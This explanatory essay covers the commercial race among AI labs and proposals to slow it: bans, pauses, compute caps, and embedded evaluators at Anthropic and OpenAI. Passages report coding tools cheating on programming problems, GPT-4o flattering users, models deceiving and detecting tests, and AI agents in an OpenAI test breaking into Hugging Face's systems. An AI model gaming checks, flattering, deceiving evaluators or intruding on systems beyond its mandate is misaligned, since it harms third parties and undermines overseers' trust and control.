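# Commercial competition and the speed of progress toward general AI

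## How firms came to compete over general AI

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several companies are trying to build it, and each knows that the others are too. Many researchers argue that this rivalry improves AI's capabilities faster than people learn to make it safe. Others respond that competition brings the benefits of AI sooner, or that the real danger is the companies' own power.

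### The terms

Definitions of general AI differ. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Associated Press' *AI companies are barrelling toward huge Wall Street debuts* (2026) defines it more loosely as AI that can surpass humans at many tasks, which existing systems already do. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei prefers the term "Powerful AI" and describes it as a country of geniuses in a datacenter. Whether AGI is near or has already arrived therefore depends on the definition used. By September 2026, OpenAI's leaders and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, were openly invoking the arrival of AGI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

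A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, describes frontier models as large general-purpose systems that can handle the most complex tasks. Capabilities work makes models able to do more, while safety work is the research and testing that makes them less likely to cause harm. The two overlap. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, and that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress still had to rise. Much of the dispute over competition is about that ratio.

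### Why being first might pay so well

General AI would be a bigger prize than an ordinary product such as a phone, because the firm that built it could sell labour in almost every kind of office work at once and use the same system for its own research. Amodei, who runs the lab Anthropic, writes of "enormous returns to intelligence in terms of power in the world", and fears that they could allow a sudden seizure of power. OpenAI once capped the returns its shareholders could earn, so that it would have no incentive to "capture value without bound" and release something catastrophically dangerous in the process. When it restructured in October 2025, it dropped the cap and also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement, a change reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026).

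Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the research that produces the next, stronger AI, would make the prize larger still. A partial version is under way. Amodei writes that within four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies, and OpenAI announced in 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern".

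This loop raises the value of a small lead. Suppose two labs are on the same path, one of them three months behind. If capability, on some agreed scale, doubles once a year, the leader is about 19% ahead. If AI researchers then speed up the work until capability doubles every three months, the leader's system will be twice as capable as the follower's. With a doubling every month, it would be eight times as capable. The follower is still only three months behind, but a customer or a military commander comparing the two systems on a given day sees a much wider gap. The leader may also be able to extend its lead beyond three months, by keeping its best model for its own researchers or by spending revenue from early sales on computing power that the follower cannot afford.

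Other forces reduce the advantage of being first. Experiments need chips no matter how clever the researcher is, staff take ideas with them when they change jobs, and a follower can train its own model on the outputs of a leader's. An early start has also not secured a lasting lead so far. OpenAI opened the mass market for chatbots, but *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reported that Anthropic was overtaking it on revenue by August 2026. Still, firms invest based on what they expect, and they will spend heavily to avoid second place if a winner-takes-most outcome merely looks plausible.

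### From DeepMind to DeepSeek

In January 2014, Google bought DeepMind, a London lab founded to build general AI, for a reported £400 million. The purchase worried Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind. In May 2015, Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that if somebody was going to build such AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public years later in a lawsuit between the two men. In December 2015, they and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit, saying that research free from financial obligations could better serve humanity.

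The freedom did not last, because large models are expensive to train. In 2019 OpenAI set up a profit-making arm and raised $1 billion from Microsoft. Amodei, who had led research there, left with several colleagues, and in 2021 they formed Anthropic, arguing that a more safety-minded lab should be working at the frontier. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were started by people who distrusted the leading lab at the time, and each became another competitor.

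ChatGPT turned a contest among researchers into a commercial one. Anthropic had finished a chatbot in the summer of 2022 but did not release it, partly because it feared setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Within weeks Google's management declared an internal "code red" and moved staff onto AI products that the company had been slow to release. In February 2023 Google announced its answer, Bard, one day before Microsoft put an OpenAI model into its search engine. Bard's first advertisement contained a factual error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. That April Google merged its two AI research groups under DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in turn declared a "code red" after Google released Gemini 3.

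Until January 2025, most people in the industry thought the serious competitors were all American, counting DeepMind because Google owned it. That month DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, a model that anyone could download and that came close to OpenAI's best on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for the underlying model cost under $6 million. Nvidia lost close to $600 billion in market value on 27 January. Altman called the new competitor invigorating and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. His statement is about as direct as any linking one firm's move to a change in another's timetable, but it concerns release dates, and a firm can release a finished model sooner without having built it any faster.

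By early 2026 the rivalry was affecting the labs' safety commitments. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Anthropic would now delay a potentially catastrophic model only for as long as it believed it had a significant lead. Around the same time, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude, Anthropic's model, and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, while saying it shared many of Anthropic's concerns.

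### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It made an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI would agree on the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

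The wording leaves OpenAI to decide whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is to building general AI, with no outside arbiter. The same charter commits OpenAI to staying on the cutting edge of capabilities, because policy and safety advocacy alone "would be insufficient". If OpenAI does stay ahead, it will seldom have to step aside for a rival.

OpenAI issued a new statement of principles in April 2026. Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that the promise to step aside no longer appears in it. In *Our principles*, OpenAI instead expects "periods" in which it will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" until they have sufficiently solved serious safety problems. This is weaker than the old promise because it doesn't oblige OpenAI to give way to anyone, but it is also broader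 because it could cover several labs holding back together. OpenAI did not clearly withdraw the earlier charter, which was still on its website in June 2026.

### The field in December 2026

The strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the leading labs have stronger ones they have not released. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. These trail the leaders by some months.

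Staying at the front of AI development takes enormous amounts of computing power. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the whole year, with Amazon's $220 billion the largest share. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that the full-year total is nearly three times the level of two years before. Not all of this money goes toward competing over general AI, since the totals include data centres that serve ordinary cloud customers and, in Amazon's case, warehouses.

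The labs that rent computing capacity have committed to spend far more than they earn. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, over twelve times the figure a year earlier. Its revenue for the whole first half of the year was $16.3 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026). *Anthropic IPO leads AI's $235 billion dealmaking blitz* (Primack, 2026) reported that the company has committed roughly $750 billion to computing power over the coming years.

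Commitments on that scale have sent the labs to the stock market:

- Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) put the gross proceeds of the offering at about $93.5 billion, and sold a further $26.0 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies. Google and Microsoft were among the seven, so both own part of a firm they compete with.
- SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed Musk's AI lab xAI in early 2026. Its own share sale followed in June, a $75 billion deal that Dina (2026), in *SpaceX IPO*, treated as the benchmark for the AI labs lining up behind it. In October SpaceX borrowed another $40 billion to lease AI chips.
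- Meta, already listed, said in October that it would seek up to $95 billion for its AI buildout, by selling ordinary shares and preferred shares that convert into them.
- OpenAI has yet to list. Altman said in September that the company would not rush, as Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, reported, and the expected date is now the first half of 2027.

In September, OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. Investors showed less interest than it expected, and it now seeks at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) described a first instalment in November.

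### Three contests under one name

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's co-founder Greg Brockman published on 30 November 2026, separates a commercial view of AI development from a national and a human one. On the commercial view, they write, competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Commercial competition, which is only part of what people call "the AI race", itself includes two contests that reward different things.

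Customers choose a model based on what it can do now and what it costs. Speed helps a lab win customers, but a reputation for restraint can also help. After Anthropic refused the Defense Department, its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts, and some ChatGPT users switched to Claude to protest OpenAI's deal.

Investors and staff care more about what a lab will build next. Michael Field, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, told the Associated Press that the companies are "burning through cash to win the AI race" and that selling shares to the public is their cheapest way to raise more. Such a lab has to persuade investors that its next model will justify the chips it has already ordered. This makes it hard to delay a model voluntarily, even when existing customers are content. Researchers are scarce and tend to want to work on the strongest systems, though some leave for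 reasons of conscience. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in 2026, saying that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

States compete for military and economic power, and their rivalry would continue even if every American lab had the same owner. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was referring to this rivalry when he said that America cannot pause because China will not. An American law that bound every American lab would ease their competition for customers and capital but would not bind Chinese labs. When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, with the support of the heads of three rival labs, the proposal therefore covered evaluators inside companies, common limits among democracies, and an approach to authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible".

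## The case for limiting the race by law

If AI labs design their own slowdown, they still decide how fast AI develops, and they profit from speed. Several groups want governments to decide instead, but they disagree about how much to forbid.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues for safety and security standards that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce. His chapter, "Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster", appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that the physicist Max Tegmark founded and chairs, wants to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities, until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it safely. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban it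 permanently. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect human extinction if anyone builds it with methods like today's. They explain this view in *The Problem*, written with Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025).

### Five steps to a binding limit

1. Being first pays, or at least firms expect it to, which is enough to make them hurry. FLI's president, Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Chapter 8*, of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, calls general AI "power-absorbing rather than power-granting", which would make the prize an illusion.
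2. Safety costs time. Testing a model, fixing the faults and securing it against theft take weeks or months in which a rival can release first. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count this pressure among the things that make every other AI risk more likely and more severe.
3. The harm falls on everyone. A firm that hurries keeps the extra sales, while most of the added danger falls on people outside it. This is a hazard externality: a risk that the firm creates but has little reason to count.
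4. No firm can slow down alone. A lab that waits loses ground to labs that don't. Anthropic itself said in June 2026 that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026).
5. So a limit must bind every firm. Under a common rule, meaning one limit on all competing labs at once, each firm can accept a delay because its rivals face the same one. Aguirre argues that governments have to impose this on companies and then make agreements with each other, since a company can get around a local prohibition by moving.

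A firm's interest can differ greatly from the public's. Suppose, for illustration, that skipping three months of tests would earn a lab $10 billion and add a 0.1% chance of a disaster costing the world $100 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, ten times the gain. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, so a lab worth $1 trillion has an expected loss of only $1 billion and would expect to gain by skipping the tests. Suing the company afterwards wouldn't solve this, because it could never pay the full damages, which is a reason to require permission in advance. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) asked for licences both before development and before release, as well as liability for companies and criminal liability for executives.

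Three of the steps are factual claims that evidence could overturn: that being first is profitable, that safety work takes time, and that no firm can slow down alone. The claim about harm is partly factual, since it depends on how likely a disaster is and who would suffer from it, even if those questions are hard to answer. It also depends on a moral judgement about whether a company may impose that risk on people who never agreed to it.

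Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes two lab employees who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill for different kinds of reasons. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, forecast that the most likely outcome of the current path was an existential catastrophe. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". His objection might still hold if the odds improved.

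The conclusion also depends on a value judgement about whether the benefits of delay outweigh its harms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If so, a long halt would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented, and someone could accept the first four steps of the argument but still think the halt was not worth those deaths.

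Competition matters less to Yudkowsky and Soares than to Brundage. They argue that if today's methods would produce a lethal superintelligence, a monopoly would be as dangerous as a race, and governments would have to stop it too. Brundage thinks competition has many benefits but should be restrained.

### Does safety really cost time?

This is the weakest of the five steps. If careful work also improved products, firms would do it without a law.

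Brundage's best evidence is about how long labs test models before release. He wrote in 2025 that labs were giving outside testers between a few days and a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. He accepts that better processes have made testing quicker, but argues that if they explained the whole change, labs would be fixing a larger share of known or easily found faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and coding tools including Anthropic's Claude Code cheated on programming problems. These examples aren't conclusive, because Brundage doesn't count the faults fixed and missed, and a more capable model with more users will attract more complaints even if it was tested just as well.

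Customers also push firms to take care, since a business that pays for a coding assistant doesn't want faked results. Carelessness can also slow a firm down. In the summer of 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Stronger containment might have prevented the delay.

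However, customers push only for the kinds of safety they can see and benefit from. They can't easily tell whether a lab could stop a foreign government from stealing its model, and they lose no money when the model helps a stranger plan an attack. Brundage cites researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, who found that the labs were years away from reliable defences against the most capable state hackers. The labs themselves expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years. Customers sometimes even reward a model's flaws. GPT-4o began flattering users partly because OpenAI had trained it on their thumbs-up ratings.

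Good engineering may not be enough either. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Engineers can remove the faults they know how to look for. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and customers' experience with weaker models would not reveal this in time.

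The claim that safety work takes time is therefore more convincing in a narrower form. Competing firms have good reason to pay for reliability, but much less reason to spend weeks protecting people who will never be their customers.

### What a ban, a pause and a compute cap would forbid

| Remedy | What it forbids | What stays legal | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Building or releasing any system above a set level of ability | Less capable AI | Never, unless lawmakers repeal it |
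| Pause | Developing more capable models | Using existing models | On a fixed date, or when stated conditions hold |
| Cap on training compute | Training runs that use more than a set amount of computation | Any model trained with less | When governments raise or remove the cap |

How far a ban reaches depends on its definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, includes any system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A system that matches people is general AI on most definitions, so the bill would outlaw what the labs say they are trying to build. Regulators might also have to decide whether some models already on sale count. The definition also covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level, and systems able to plan and carry out the overthrow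 of a government. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison under the bill.

A ban based on ability is hard to apply in practice because a lab may not know what a model can do until it has trained it. The bill would therefore have a new federal agency monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Sanders and Casar were still promoting the ban on 1 December 2026, after Amodei had proposed milder legislation, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

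The same bill would pause development of advanced AI until the agency was running and had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Officials could meet those conditions fairly quickly without anyone having learned how to control a superintelligence.

FLI's October 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". This is a conditional pause, and it applies only to superintelligence. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* compares it with FLI's 2023 letter, which asked for a halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The 2025 statement doesn't say how much agreement counts as a consensus or who would measure it, so the prohibition could last for decades.

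The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would use a pause to begin international negotiations. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes halting AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American labs would resume research, as slowly as they could without losing the race. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a domestic law would probably not be enough.

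A compute cap limits an ingredient of AI instead of the finished system. Training compute is the total number of calculations that go into training a model. Officials can count it, and a lab can estimate it before starting a training run, so the lab knows whether the run is legal. Aguirre compares advanced AI chips to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and very hard to make. Manufacturers could also build in a check on a chip's location, or limit the size of a cluster by fixing which other chips each chip may connect to. A built-in meter could stop the chip after a set amount of work unless a regulator renews its licence.

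Better algorithms would gradually weaken a cap on computing power. If researchers halved the computation needed for a given result every year, then after three years a lab could build, within the same cap, a model that would have needed eight times as much computing at the start. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap to stop capability from rising. Brundage adds that data centres look much the same from outside whatever they are doing, and that one country can operate a data centre in another. He wants to track computing power mainly to check that firms comply with safety standards, and to cut off the supply of chips if they don't.

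Sanders had earlier tried a blunter version of this approach. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to impose a moratorium on AI data centres (Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Halting new construction would limit the industry's total computing power, but a lab could still devote more of its existing chips to a single, larger model.

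### Why careful labs don't reassure these critics

To these critics, a lab founded to be careful, as OpenAI and Anthropic both were, is one more competitor. It needs models near the frontier to influence the field, and it has to win customers and investors to pay for them, which gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Brundage observes that AI companies often define themselves against one another, some as safer and others as less ideological or more transparent, and that mutual suspicion has led to more such companies.

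The critics also distrust promises that a company can rewrite. Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* lists pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt work if their models became too dangerous, and says none of the three has taken meaningful steps to back them up. That is a little unfair, because OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face breach, and both OpenAI and Anthropic said they had halted development over safety concerns, then resumed with new safeguards, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). But each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), Tegmark praised Anthropic for refusing the Defense Department's demands, but said that people's safety "must not be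 at the mercy of a company's internal policy".

Amodei's defence is that a careful lab can start a race to the top, in which companies compete on safety as well as capability. If Anthropic shows that it can build carefully and still make money, rivals lose an excuse for not doing the same, and they can copy its methods. Some evidence supports this. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and within about eight months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar policies. But Brundage points out that by 2025 all three policies said the company might relax its safeguards if others did.

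In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes between progress in making AI safe, the ability to evaluate its risks, and the ability to hold back capabilities when necessary. A careful lab can share the first two by publishing its research and tests, but it can't do much to hold back capabilities while its rivals keep going.

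Some people who would welcome a global pause still want the careful labs to stay in the race. Alexander (2026) argues in *Against SURA* that if governments fail to agree, the best remaining plan is for safety-minded companies to keep the lead and use the time it gives them for safety research just before they build superintelligence. A lab that had already quit the race would not have that time. The plan works only if the research takes no longer than the lead, which is perhaps a few months. Lifland doubts that researchers are even a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to make a superintelligence safe.

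The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that the careful labs are offering far less time than that. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment and a "first small step", to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving future models. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from dangerous capabilities, so the waits would total 12 weeks.

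## The case for leading firms to slow down together

Amodei also thinks a lab achieves little by waiting alone. Since he helped found Anthropic, he has argued that careful firms should stay at the frontier and draw their rivals toward better practice. In September 2026 he added that the leading firms should slow down together.

### How a careful leader could change its rivals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei explains the race to the top mainly through hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of a responsible practice they associated with it. When candidates accept, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. After a few candidates do, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in it. Repeatedly losing good researchers for the same reason gives a lab a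 motive to change, and customers and journalists can add similar pressure. Rivals can also adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes without paying to invent them.

Amodei's evidence for the hiring effect is his own experience, and a company that shows interest in a practice hasn't necessarily adopted it. The effect is probably stronger for practices that job candidates can see and rivals can easily copy, such as a written safety policy, than for holding back a profitable model.

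Amodei also admits to "a real tension" in the strategy. The leading company can do more to raise the others' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic's presence at the front therefore makes AI safer only if its influence on how rivals build outweighs its influence on how fast they build. Amodei believes the company's record supports the strategy, despite many mistakes, and says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. His belief is hard to check because nobody can observe how the field would have developed without Anthropic. He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. A careful lab could therefore choose to stay slightly behind, giving up some influence to avoid raising the pace.

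### Why Amodei wants to slow down now

Amodei's argument was mostly about how companies should build AI until 2026, when his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, addressed how fast they should build it. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he took the phrase from an open letter that 1,224 employees of frontier labs had signed. Amodei defines pacing as companies taking enough time to make each model safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so. It doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

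He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, and he fears that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is the Hugging Face breach. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of AI agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet by hijacking the computers on it.

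Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers couldn't have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world and were incapable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He writes that studying how they might misbehave felt like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do cheat and deceive, so researchers can provoke a fault, look for its cause and test a remedy. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

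This is a good argument about laboratory research, but governments could have spent 2023 writing rules and training inspectors, neither of which required more capable models. When Anthropic announced its first partnership for embedded evaluation in September 2026, it acknowledged that there were still no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Amodei himself lists public deliberation among the benefits of going slower.

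He still opposes a full stop. In his November essay he calls it infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose AI's benefits. He also believes that companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, sees a more fatalistic motive. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, he says people in the industry assume that someone will eventually invent anything that can be invented. On that assumption an indefinite pause is impractical, but "just enough drag" might give people time to put safeguards in place.

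### Evaluators first, then agreements

Martin compares the labs' reluctance to slow down alone to a prisoner's dilemma, in which rivals who can't trust each other all end up worse off. Alaga and Schuett's earlier paper, *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that labs test their models for dangerous capabilities and that a lab whose model fails should pause some of its work. Other labs would learn of the failure and pause related work too, until they met agreed safety conditions. These pauses would follow a failed test, whereas Amodei wants to limit the speed of progress before anything fails.

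Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access like an employee's. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. A lab could then offer to hold back for as long as its rivals do, because the evaluators would notice if a rival stopped holding back.

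Outside testers had usually examined a model shortly before release. Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a model can do serious damage inside the company months before customers see it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model, which testers can't learn from the model alone. Some models can also tell when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may be misleading.

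The next step is for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law is an obstacle because an agreement among rivals to develop products more slowly can look like a cartel. Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Even a sincere safety agreement could protect the companies that sign it from newcomers, which is a reason for a government to set the limit itself.

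The last step is coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China. Amodei accepts that without it, democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. If American labs are six months ahead and slow to two-thirds of their normal speed while Chinese labs carry on as before, the Americans will make 12 months of progress in 18 months and lose their lead. They will have gained six months for safety work, equal to their original lead. A gentler slowdown would spread the same six months over a longer period.

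Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but the best Chinese models trail by only months, so American labs can't gain that much time by themselves unless their lead grows. He wants to keep American controls on chip exports, which might help. Chinese labs that learn from American models would also slow down somewhat if they had fewer advances to copy. Otherwise the plan depends on the Chinese government. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes a hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House agreed on with China, though it doesn't limit what either country builds.

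### What the heads of the labs said on 12 September

The heads of three rival labs endorsed Amodei's essay within nine hours of its publication at 10 a.m. Eastern time, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk, who controls xAI through SpaceX, responded an hour after publication with "Dario is right." Altman wrote at 12:30 p.m., "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote at 7 p.m. that the essay pointed toward the right path and that the details "need working through".

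Altman went further than the other two. He promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. In an interview released the same day, he also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Investors took the statements seriously enough that AI stocks fell the following week.

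David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that their announcements were a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season stunt. This is a fair test whatever his motives, because the labs don't need a new law to do several of the things they had endorsed.

### What each firm has done since

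Anthropic moved first, announcing a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September to build up independent evaluation. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. On 15 October, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The biosecurity organisation SecureBio also evaluates Anthropic's models, and Anthropic has held early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic's only clear restriction on its own speed is still its 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research.

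OpenAI named four outside assessors in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Three of the arrangements differ considerably:

| Evaluator and host | Team and length of stay | Access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, continuing | Employee-like, including internal tools | Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions |
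| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, plus selected tests and records | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |

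The METR details come from Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms at OpenAI.

OpenAI's programme falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.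 OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI is retreating from Altman's pledge. The company says the programme meets its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI doesn't mention the stronger promise of 12 September. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

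The episode is a useful test of the race to the top. Anthropic made a commitment, and its closest rival, OpenAI, promised the same day to match it but delivered a weaker version two months later. Anthropic's example probably had some effect, but OpenAI also had to respond to its own security incident and honour a White House agreement.

The OpenAI assessments also don't check whether the company has slowed down. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Apollo will study whether models try to undermine their developers' control, Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for faults such as deception, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models. This work could make OpenAI's systems safer, but a rival deciding whether to hold back would learn little from it about OpenAI's pace.

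Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The delay was a commercial sacrifice, since Anthropic was gaining customers at the time. The postponed share sale is harder to interpret, because OpenAI was struggling to raise as much private money as it wanted that autumn and may also have had commercial reasons to wait.

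Neither Google DeepMind nor SpaceX appears to have announced an embedded team with employee-like access or a waiting period like Anthropic's. SpaceX borrowed money in October to lease AI chips, which suggests that Musk's endorsement hasn't reduced his demand for computing power.

### Whether the speakers can police themselves

The political scientist Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's company is winning that race. When Amodei called for restraint, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. In a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale, which went ahead in November.

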